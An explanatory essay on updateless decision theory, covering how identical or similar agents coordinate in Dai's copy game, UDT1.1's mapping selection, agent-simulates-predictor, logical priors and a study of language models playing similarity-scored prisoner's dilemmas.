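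They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave −5. In all 26 runs where two networks simply took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage, then partly unlearned this cooperation, settling on partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77.

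These results concern the principals' choice of program and leave open what S should do once it is running. A principal who lowers the threshold causes the other program to receive a higher difference score, so even a causal decision theorist would submit a cooperative program. Oesterheld and colleagues say they analyse the principals' choice to avoid the philosophical dispute about the agent's choice. An agent that has already received a low difference score still faces the question of whether its choice counts for both programs.

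### Similarity scores and agents that predict themselves

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) give each pair of players a similarity b between 0 and 1, the probability that if one player switched strategies, the other would switch in the same way. When b is 0, each player takes the other's strategy as fixed, which gives the standard Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players treat each other as exact copies. In Oesterheld and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 for certain but loses G with probability b. Cooperating is therefore better when b is above 1/G, which is ½ if G is 2.

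The number b plays the same role as r − s did earlier, and the definition doesn't explain where b comes from. Kundu and colleagues present it mainly as a description of how language models behave. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would defect whatever b is.

In one experiment, nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told that the other player was a certain percentage similar to them, but not how this was measured. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff, and many treated the percentage as the probability that the other player would make the same choice.

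That is reasonable only if the score measures dependence between the two choices in this game. Kundu and colleagues next told the models that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas or expert-level exam questions, but the choice of test made little difference. Some models cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

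Real scores also depended on how similarity was measured. When the researchers compared answers to a very hard exam, similarity was low and the models nearly always defected. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores even on that exam. Neither method measures r − s. Two programs can agree on exam questions because the questions have right answers, or on a game because both nearly always defect.

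An agent could estimate the dependence from its own model of the world instead of being given a score, as the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. According to Kundu and colleagues, later work by Meulemans and others (2026) has language models infer their similarity to other players from a record of past interactions. Kundu and colleagues also report a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the agents expected to share their reasoning rather than on whether they were the same model. Shared reasoning is closer to what UDT requires, since copies of one model can reason differently if they have different instructions, and different models can reach the same decision for the same reasons.

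## Why can identical copies fail to coordinate?

In most of the problems so far, an agent that recognises its copies does well by having them all make the same choice. In 2010, Dai found a game in which two copies need to make different choices. UDT1 can fail this game even though the copies aren't disguised and both want the same outcome.

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10. If they match, neither gets anything.

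People find this game easy. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Dai's post, noticed that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B, and chose A in the hope that the copy would think of the same pairing. Dai replied that the question was whether an algorithm meant for every decision problem could find a good choice by considering logical correlation alone, not how to find one in this particular game.

### Why neither correlation helps

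When UDT1 receives the input 1, it scores A and B separately. Each score depends on what M predicts the other copy will return, so M must estimate how S(2) depends on S(1).

Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. Nothing in the game favours either letter, so by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Both options are then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose the agent believes that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B and, by symmetry, that S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options appear to win the money, so the agent has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first letter in the alphabet, and it returns A. The other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and also returns A. Both get nothing, and their belief that their choices would differ is false.

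Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best overall strategy, assuming that choosing the best output for each input would produce one. The game is a counterexample to that assumption. Dai suspected that timeless decision theory had the same bug, but wasn't sure.

### Choosing the whole mapping

UDT1.1 is Dai's repair. The agent puts its input aside and considers every input-output mapping f that it could implement. For each one it computes

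EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent program implements f. It finds the best mapping, f*, and only then looks up its input X and returns f*(X). Dai's game has four mappings.

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, between f₃ and f₄, but now it is harmless. Both copies apply the same tie-breaking rule to the same list, so both choose f₃. Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

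The revision also settles part of Drescher's question about which facts M may use, because the agent now does not use its input until the last step.

The repair requires the players to break ties in the same way. Suppose the second player runs S′, which also compares whole mappings but prefers f₄ when f₃ and f₄ tie. S returns A on the input 1, S′ returns A on the input 2, and both get nothing. S′ isn't logically equivalent to S, but the two might differ only in how they break ties, and M could easily fail to detect that difference.

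McAllister asked what would happen if the players had different code and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Neither player would know how the other represents the symbols, or which it puts first. One commenter answered that spades conventionally come before clubs. Another searched the web and found only weak support for this convention, with 4,090 results for the list of suits that starts with spades and 2,950 for the list that starts with clubs.

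### Is the game really impossible for UDT1?

Nesov thought Dai had wrongly assumed symmetry and left out probabilities. If S(1) is A, then assuming it is B implies anything, so one can't derive "S(1) = B implies S(2) = A" from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = B". M supplies probabilities for such statements, and these need not stay the same when A and B are swapped.

Dai answered that some part of the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and that UDT1 has no such part. One reply was that 1 and 2 are different inputs, and that the asymmetry would come from the details of what M manages to prove with limited resources.

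A very small asymmetry can be enough to stop identical copies from coordinating. Suppose M assigns a probability to each pair of outputs, and each copy conditions on its own option. In the table, AB means that copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

| AA | AB | BA | BB | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A (tie) | A (tie) | $0 |
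| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | A | B | $10 |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | B | B | $0 |

In the second row, if copy 1 returns A, the chance that copy 2 returns B is 0.26/0.51, or about 51%. If copy 1 returns B, the chance that copy 2 returns A is 0.24/0.49, or about 49%. Copy 1 therefore returns A, and a similar calculation leads copy 2 to return B. In the third row, M makes A slightly more likely than B for both copies. Each copy calculates that the other is more likely to return A, so each returns B.

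Nesov was therefore right that UDT1 can win, but nothing ensures that M favors one of the winning pairs rather than one letter. A weaker form of Dai's complaint still holds, that UDT1 wins this game only by luck.

### McAllister's table

McAllister sided with Nesov and wrote out an M with which UDT1 wins. The game has two inputs, two outputs and four possible histories, so M needs 16 values. Each row below gives the probabilities of the histories under one supposition.

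| Supposition | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 returns A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 1 returns B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 2 returns A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 returns B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

McAllister gave the histories AB and BA a utility of 20, for the two prizes together, and the others a utility of 0. Copy 1 expects 20 from A and 0 from B, so it returns A. Copy 2 expects 0 from A and 20 from B, so it returns B. The formula for UDT1 permits an M that produces these expectations, so some UDT1 agents win the game.

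Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then "baptized them with mathematical intuition". The same method could prove that some UDT1 agent makes the right choice in any problem, or that one makes the worst possible choice.

McAllister responded by looking for general conditions on M that don't mention which outputs win, and proposed three:

- M is certain. On each supposition, it gives one history a probability of 1.
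- M is accurate. The agent really gets the utility that it expects from the output it returns.
- M is accurate under surgery. Suppose someone interfered with the program and changed its output on one input, leaving its output on the other input alone. The resulting history would be the one that M predicts for the changed output.

Eight of the 16 values must be 0 because M must be consistent with the supposition. If copy 1 returns A, for instance, the history can't be BA or BB. The other eight form four pairs that each sum to 1, and certainty makes one member of each pair 1 and the other 0. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. McAllister sorted them by what copy 1 expects from copy 2.

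1. Copy 1 expects B whatever it returns itself. It returns A to win the money. The other two conditions then require copy 2 to expect AA if it returns A and AB if it returns B, so copy 2 returns B. This is the table above, and both copies get $10.
2. Copy 1 expects A whatever it returns itself. It returns B, copy 2 returns A for the corresponding reason, and both again get $10.
3. Copy 1 expects the opposite of its own letter. Both options look equally good. Say that it breaks the tie by returning A, so that copy 2 returns B. M predicted that copy 2 would have returned A if copy 1 had returned B. But surgery on copy 1's output leaves copy 2's B in place, so the prediction is wrong. The table also fails if copy 1 breaks the tie the other way.
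4. Copy 1 expects the same letter as its own. Both options look worthless. Whichever it returns, accuracy under surgery makes copy 2 return the other letter. The pair then wins money that copy 1 didn't expect, so M isn't accurate.

Only two tables survive, one from each of the first two cases, and both win.

This still didn't satisfy Nesov, who asked which of the two tables M would produce. McAllister suggested that the agent's builder could break the tie alphabetically. Nesov replied that M is a general algorithm that computes probabilities from the world program, so the builder doesn't choose its outputs for a particular game. If neither the builder nor the agent can work out which table is right, M's probabilities should reflect that uncertainty, which the first condition forbids.

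The surviving tables are also odd in that each copy treats the other's letter as fixed. McAllister's conditions eliminate the correlations that Dai considered, in which the copies match or differ whatever happens. So these agents win by assuming that neither copy's output depends on the other's. McAllister suspected that in other problems something "far more subtle" would have to replace the surgery condition.

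Nesov also came to see more difficulty in the game. A single program determines what both copies will do before they receive their numbers, but once their inputs differ, Nesov wrote, it is "far from clear" how one can control the other. Nesov still expected that there was some way to coordinate at that point, because the same problem can arise between agents that have nothing in common.

### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing one

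McAllister's conditions identify a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Dai's game has two Nash equilibria that win the money, f₃ and f₄.

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev observes that if all players have the same utility function, then "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium with the highest achievable expected utility. A player can therefore follow UDT without first proving anything about how the others think, since none of them has a reason to cheat. A commenter objected that UDT may be the wrong choice if the others aren't using it. For instance, if copy 2 were a program that always returned A, copy 1 would earn nothing by following f₃. Slepnev agreed that the argument justifies only *assuming* that the others use UDT, and admitted to going back and forth about the whole idea.

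In the discussion, Slepnev used two games to explain what UDT1.1 adds. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the first game, Alice and Bob each get $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both "always 1" and "always 2" are equilibria, so the players have to choose between them. Slepnev thinks UDT1 can do this. Alice and Bob receive the same input, so one output determines what both do, and output 2 gets them $200 each.

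In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both players obey, each gets $500. If only one obeys, each gets $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but Slepnev argues that UDT1 can't reach it. The agents he has in mind act on proofs. A UDT1 agent told to press 1 looks for a proof of what happens if everyone given that instruction obeys it. There may be no such proof, because the other player may have been told to press 2. A UDT1.1 agent considers the mapping "obey every instruction" and can prove that it leads to $500.

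Another participant in the discussion couldn't see why the second game needs UDT1.1, since obeying looks better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. Let u be the probability that the other player obeys if S obeys, and v the probability if S doesn't. Obeying is worth 500u + 100(1 − u) = 100 + 400u, and disobeying is worth 100v. Since v can't be more than 1, obeying is at least as good even if it makes the other player less likely to obey, and the options tie only if u = 0 and v = 1. The second game is therefore easy for an agent using almost any M, though it is hard for one that needs a proof. Slepnev accepted that the distinction between the two versions might become less clear once agents use probabilities, and said that the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

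For an agent that uses probabilities, a small change makes the first game harder than the second. Suppose the players are numbered 1 and 2, so that their inputs differ, and M assigns probability 1 to the other player pressing button 1 whatever S does. S then presses button 1, and so does the other player. Each gets the expected $100, and if only one player had chosen differently, they would have got nothing, as M predicts. M meets all of McAllister's conditions, yet the players earn half of what they could have had. The conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but not the best one. In Dai's game, both of the equilibria they allow happen to be as good as possible.

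Jessica Taylor proved a general result of this kind in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In these environments, agents are separate from the world and choose using only their current observation. A policy meets Taylor's local condition, roughly, if an agent who follows it and reasons by causal decision theory never wants to depart from it. The agent estimates where it is using the self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities that contain more copies of the agent. Every globally optimal policy meets this condition, but some policies that meet it aren't globally optimal.

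For example, suppose a driver will pass two exits that look the same, and can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver's policy is to leave at every exit, the driver must be at the first one. Driving on would lead to the second exit, where the policy is to leave and get 0, so the driver leaves, even though a policy of always driving on is worth 2. UDT1 drives past both exits, because they give it the same input and it chooses one output for both. It coordinates all the calls that share an input, and UDT1.1 also coordinates calls with different inputs.

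Economists have studied similar cases as games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what they once knew or did. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends an approach that splits such a player into several selves, and applies it to games with more than one player. It defines four kinds of equilibrium and proves that every finite game has at least one of each. This doesn't guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium. Slepnev's first game has two equilibria, and one is worth half as much as the other.

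### The cost of considering every mapping

A 2024 series of posts on UDT1.01, a version of the theory, describes the same gap by treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, with all players sharing a utility function. UDT1 acts like one player who chooses without considering what the others are deciding, while UDT1.1 chooses for the whole team.

Choosing for the team takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row, with two possible actions each time, and learns one bit after each. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations, so it must compare 2¹⁰²³ mappings, or about 10³⁰⁸. The number of mappings grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. If the inputs have no maximum length, there are infinitely many mappings, and McAllister pointed out that there may be no best one. Nesov answered that the formula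 defines a good decision and was never meant as a procedure for finding one.

No shortcut works for every world. For any mapping, one can construct a world that gives a high reward if the agent follows that mapping in every situation and a low reward otherwise. An agent that hasn't considered the mapping can't find the high reward through small improvements. The 2024 posts conclude that progress depends on considering only worlds with more structure, and attribute about a decade of slow progress on UDT to the lack of such restrictions. They also note that UDT1.1 assumes the agent has a vast amount of information about how the world responds to each mapping, without explaining how the agent got it.

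### When the names of the options matter

Dai's copies can tell themselves apart by their numbers, but *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* considers exact copies in the same surroundings, who play two games with pennies. In the correlation game, each player picks heads or tails, and both get one unit of utility if the picks match. A superrational player (one who expects similar reasoners to choose alike) knows that the other player will do the same thing, so it picks heads for some trivial reason, such as alphabetical order, and wins.

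In the anti-correlation game, each player gets one unit if the two players pick differently. A player who knows that its copy will do the same thing can do no better than pick at random, which wins half the time. If the copies' random number generators produce the same result, the copies always lose.

The two games differ only in how the options are labeled, since swapping "heads" and "tails" for one player turns matching picks into different picks. Standard game theory analyzes a game the same way whatever its options are called. Superrational reasoning analyzes the two games differently, even though the players' interests are the same in both. The post argues that this reasoning is correct in both games and that no future theory of rationality can remove the difference.

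UDT1.1 doesn't help here either. The copies receive the same input, so every mapping gives them the same output. In Dai's game, the copies receive different numbers, so UDT1.1 can choose a mapping that gives them different outputs.

The same renaming works on Dai's game, and it weakens the argument from symmetry. Call copy 2's options B and A instead of A and B. The copies now win if they return the same letter, so believing that they will match means expecting to win rather than to lose. "The copies will match" therefore has no meaning until we specify which of copy 2's options corresponds to which of copy 1's. The code settles this for copies with identical inputs, but when the inputs differ, S can treat the letters differently, so M can't assume that copies with the same code will return the same letter.

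A commenter suggested letting the players see their numbers, the same fix that works for Dai's game. The author replied that if the players can see numbers, twins in the prisoner's dilemma needn't play the same way either. This is a real drawback, because the argument for cooperating with a twin depends on both having the same input, and numbers that let copies choose different letters also let one of them defect.

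Another reply came from someone who works on distributed computing, the study of many processors that run the same program. That field treats agreeing on a value and breaking a symmetry as two different tasks. If the copies can communicate, each can toss a coin n times and send the results to the other. If the results differ, the copy whose results form the smaller binary number picks heads and the other picks tails. If they match, each picks at random. This method wins with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is over 99.9% for ten tosses. It works only if the copies' coins are independent. Perfect copies would toss the same sequence, and each could predict the other's message from its own.

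### Copies that want different things

Selfish copies can also fail to coordinate when they receive different inputs. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one deterministic agent. After the copying, one learns that it is the guard and the other learns that it is the inmate. The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position. The last column averages the payoffs over the two roles, which is how an agent would value each mapping before learning its role.

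| Mapping | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Only the inmate cooperates | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Only the guard cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Functional decision theory, in its main published form, evaluates an act by changing the decision function's output only for the agent's actual observations. The guard therefore changes the output for "guard" and leaves the output for "inmate" alone. With the inmate's choice fixed, the guard does better by defecting. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect. Adding a common cause of both outputs to the causal graph doesn't help, because Pearl's operation cuts the arrows that lead into the output it changes. An agent that expected to play this game would prefer to follow a theory that chooses a whole mapping from observations to actions, since cooperating in both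 roles gives the highest average payoff.

This is the bug that Dai found in UDT1, and it has the same fix. The commenter Menotim pointed out in *In the authors’ preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies* that Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies. The original poster accepted that this version avoids the problem.

The repair works because both players started as one agent, which cared about both because it didn't yet know its role. Dai's harder game has no such common starting point. Its two agents differ only in their preferences, and each must return C or D without randomising.

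| | Other returns C | Other returns D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The agents need to return different letters, as in the first game, but whichever returns D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Dai wanted a single kind of reasoning that gives sensible answers in both this game and the prisoner's dilemma, but the obvious candidates don't.

| How each agent reasons | Prisoner's dilemma | Dai's harder game |
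|---|---|---|
| "We will return the same letter" | Both cooperate: 3 each | Both options look worthless |
| "We will return different letters" | Both defect: 1 each | Both return D: 0 each |
| "I'll do my part in the mapping that is best for me" | Both defect: 1 each | Both return D: 0 each |
| "I'll do my part in the mapping with the best average" | Both cooperate: 3 each | A tie at an average of 4.5 |

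The third line is UDT1.1 with selfish preferences. Each agent picks the mapping in which it returns D and the other returns C, so both return D and get nothing. When the agents shared a utility function, the two mappings were equally good, and any tie-breaking rule worked as long as both agents used it. Here they disagree about which mapping is better, even though each would much prefer its second choice to nothing.

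The last line does best, but neither agent has reason to choose it based on its own preferences alone. It also assumes that the agents' utilities can be compared. Each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of one agent's numbers by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but the average would then favour whichever mapping gives that agent its 5. The agents need a rule for setting the scales before they can agree on an average, and choosing that rule already settles much of their disagreement.

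Dai thought the agents could reach either of the good outcomes only through some accident of how they were built, because there seemed to be no principled way to choose between the two. Nesov replied that working out such examples would take a much better understanding of how agents explore the consequences of their choices.

AlephNeil had already noted in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that UDT addresses single-player decision problems and offers little guidance when several players have their own goals. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* asks how two UDT agents could predict and trust each other at all. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game many times, in reality or in imagination. In the prisoner's dilemma, such learning usually produces equilibria that allow only mutual defection.

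Slepnev limits decision theory roughly to games where the players' interests don't conflict. He allows for some differences in preferences, provided that a group of players can jointly secure the best possible outcome for every member. Both the prisoner's dilemma and Dai's harder game fall outside this limit, because no outcome is best for both players. He expects such games to have many competing solutions, and in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* he predicts that "game theory will never be reduced to decision theory". A commenter on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* is more hopeful. The commenter calls games with several agents an open problem, but expects progress in repeated games from agents based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which agents prepare for the worst case. These agents would reach outcomes that are close to efficient and give each player more than it could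 guarantee for itself, but that wouldn't help two agents who meet only once.

People working on UDT hoped that agents who each pursued their own preferences, while taking logical correlations into account, would reach an outcome that was good and fair for everyone. But in the first game, correlation wasn't enough even for two copies with the same preferences to choose different letters, so Dai thought that the general problem might have no solution of this kind. Dai suggested instead specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, then working out how to get the agents to join. One reply was that this is easy if the agents can pay each other, since they can maximise the total and divide it. If they can't, the literature on bargaining offers many solutions and no clear winner.

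## What happens to the correlation when one program can simulate the other?

In 2009 Dai described a prisoner's dilemma that goes badly for both players because one can think for longer. Two similar agents play a single round, and the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Their decisions are correlated, though not perfectly. The second player also has enough computing power to work out the first player's move by running its program.

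The second player can see the first player's move and still treat the two choices as linked, because the move is part of its input X and UDT doesn't update on X. But M can also find the move by computing it, and UDT1 has no rule that makes M ignore its own results.

Here S is the second player. As before, r is the probability that the other player cooperates if S cooperates, and s is the probability that the other player cooperates if S defects.

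| What M has worked out | r | s | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the programs are similar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| The first player cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The first player defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Logical correlation exists only in the beliefs of a reasoner who is still unsure of both outputs. Once M has computed the first player's move, r equals s and S defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

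Dai's diagnosis was that UDT1 optimises only the output Y, not how M uses its computing time. If M maximises accuracy, it will run the full simulation whenever it can. A less accurate M might earn more, but the agent can't select one. Forbidding simulation altogether wouldn't help either, since an agent that can compute its opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors should obviously do so. Dai added the problem to a list of unsolved ones.

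### Can the weaker player foresee the defection?

One reader asked how the first player could expect defection from a program that it is too weak to simulate. The first player can prove that the second will defect, without simulating it, in a line of algebra. Whatever the second player's M finds, r and s will both equal some number p, so defecting is worth 1 + 4p and cooperating is worth only 3p. Similarly, one can prove that a program never returns an odd number without running it on every input.

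The first player has to know that the second player's M will carry out the simulation. Suppose it assigns probability t to this and expects the second player to match its move otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − t) and defecting is worth 1, so the first player should cooperate if t is below 2/3. Dai's outcome therefore requires the first player to be fairly sure how the second one thinks, but not certain.

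Nesov also suggested that if the first player's move depends on the second's, a simulation might yield only a rule and not a definite move. Dai answered that the stronger player can keep simulating until the weaker one runs out of time and has to return something. Nesov's other question was why the second player would provoke mutual defection when it could instead reason about the first player's program in general terms. In Dai's formulation, the second player can't choose how to investigate, because that is determined inside M, which is a black box.

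Two programs can still cooperate when one can simulate the other. For example, two FairBots with different limits on proof length can cooperate, even though the stronger one might be able to run the weaker one's entire search. Once a FairBot finds its proof, it cooperates without checking whether defecting would now give it a higher payoff. UDT1 does check, because it maximises expected utility using everything M has computed.

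### Agent simulates predictor

The same thing can happen with only one player. In *agent simulates predictor*, an agent faces Newcomb's problem with much more computing power than Omega has. It can run Omega's reasoning to find out what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one. Omega can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that predictably took one box would get $1,000,000.

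*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. The paper credits Drescher with the puzzle and Slepnev with a formal model of it. It uses Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

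| Omega searches | The agent searches | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case the agent's search is bounded, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by tracing its run step by step. ZFC can prove this, and it can also prove that whatever Omega proves is true. There is therefore a short ZFC proof that the agent takes one box if and only if Omega predicts that it will. The agent finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and, as long as ZFC is consistent, finds no proof of anything better.

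In the second case, Omega's search is the bounded one, and the agent can trace it. If Omega fills the box, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If Omega leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and can't prove that any action leads to more. The agent takes both boxes either way, and ZFC proves this quickly, so Omega leaves the box empty.

One comment on the post defends the agent, arguing that the agent's axioms don't establish that Omega's are consistent. For all the agent knows, Omega's predictions might be worthless, so perhaps it should take both boxes. The commenter was still uneasy that the agent proves "one box leads to nothing" without also proving "one box leads to $1,000,000". If the agent had no information linking its choice to Omega's prediction, one would expect it to prove both or neither.

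Nesov doubted that the puzzle reveals a fault in UDT. In the comments on *another attempt to explain udt*, Nesov compared the weak predictor to a rock, because its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. It predicts two boxes because whoever wrote the problem stipulated that it does. Drescher replied that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision *in UDT's sense of dependence*, which leaves open whether that is the right sense.

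Dai returned to the thread thirteen years later and sided with Drescher. Unlike a rock, the predictor reasons about the agent. It can infer that a UDT1.1 agent, which ignores its observations but still updates on logical facts, will inevitably simulate the prediction and then prefer both boxes whatever the prediction was. This seems right to me only in the sense that matters for the problem, which is that changing how the agent reasons would also change the prediction.

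Nesov now prefers a version in which the agent can choose not to simulate the predictor, or can simulate it and ignore the result.

In Slepnev's companion example in the same thread, the weaker player profits from being easy to simulate. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, both get nothing, and otherwise each gets what they wrote. Two superintelligences can presumably settle on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and take the remaining $1.

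Another reader suggested that the agent could decide not to predict Omega. Slepnev agreed that this would win, but wanted a general theory that reaches the answer by itself, and existing versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". A proof-based agent won't find a proof that taking one box leads Omega to predict one box, because it doesn't know that its search will use only a small part of its computing resources. Even if the agent proved that relying on long proofs would cost it money, it couldn't act on the discovery without a rule for disregarding a valid proof it had already found.

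### Paying because of a digit of pi

UDT still counts worlds that an observation rules out, but not worlds that a computation rules out. A follow-up to Nesov's counterfactual mugging illustrates this by replacing the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would hand over the $100 on an even digit.

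An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once M has calculated the digit, it gives the odd case a probability of zero, and paying only loses $100. Leaving X out of the calculation doesn't help, because the digit didn't come from X.

Omega still needs a way to predict what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. The follow-up proposes that Omega find the part of the program that tests the digit, replace its result with "even", and run the rest. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, so the prediction depends on how Omega edits the code. This problem doesn't arise if Omega only tells the agent that the digit is even, because the program has a definite output for that input.

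Dai saw how an agent could pay Omega without imagining that pi could have been different. If Omega edits programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the edited copy. It should therefore keep acting as though it didn't know the digit's parity.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* looks at the problem from the designer's side. A designer who can't yet compute the digit wants to build an agent that will still pay after seeing a proof that the digit is even. To the agent, this is like being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4. The post suggests giving the agent a "logical prior", a set of weights for mathematical statements. Later proofs don't change these weights, just as observations don't change the weights of worlds in U.

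One commenter raised a strong objection to this. A UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation only where it is among a fixed collection of worlds, so the value of each strategy stays the same. From a proof, it learns something about the whole collection, which may change the value of every strategy. The commenter didn't know how to balance the old and new valuations and leaned towards not paying. Another participant thought that a logical prior is very likely right for someone asking what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow.

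Nobody has produced a satisfactory logical prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which records attempts made at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one that uses complete but possibly inconsistent theories. A theory's score is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, and a statement's score is that of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. This approach has a problem when Omega has to evaluate "if a digit of pi were different, the agent would pay". A theory with a wrong digit must violate a constraint somewhere, and it matters a great deal whether the violation is in the calculation of pi or in the agent's own program.

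Logical inductors don't supply such a prior either. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent can take $5 or $10, and knows a bit b that a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent also gets a large reward if b is 1 and the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. Suppose the reward is $100 and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always taking the $10 yields $10. Taking $5 when b is 0 and $10 when b is 1 yields ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50 on average.

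An agent that has updated on b never follows the better policy, because when b is 0 there is no reward, and when b is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. The post compares this to poker, and to people who refuse to comment even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have something to hide. A Bayesian agent could return to its prior over b and choose a policy from there, but a logical inductor's prices on a given day don't come from such a prior.

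### Nesov's calculator

Perhaps an agent should update on what it has proved but not on what it has observed. Nesov devised a problem to test this distinction. A student must say whether a complicated formula Q gives an even number, and at first has no idea. A calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "even", so the student writes "even". Omega then asks what to write on the student's answer sheet in the counterfactual case where the same calculator, given the same formula, displayed "odd".

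Under UDT, the student should write "odd" in the case where the calculator displays "odd", even though the student is 99% sure that Q is even and Q is the same formula in both cases. We can model this as 100 equally weighted worlds, with the calculator right in 99 of them. Omega appears only in the worlds where the calculator displays "even", and controls the sheets in the worlds where the calculator displays "odd".

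| Instruction to Omega | Correct sheets if Q is even | Correct sheets if Q is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "even" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Write "odd" | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If Q is odd, the student who sees "even" is in the one world with a faulty display, and telling Omega to write "even" spoils the other 99 sheets. This result depends on the conditions under which Omega appears. If it visited one of the 100 worlds at random and offered to copy that world's answer onto every sheet with the opposite display, all 100 sheets would be right with probability 0.99. The average would also be 99 correct sheets, so the two policies would tie.

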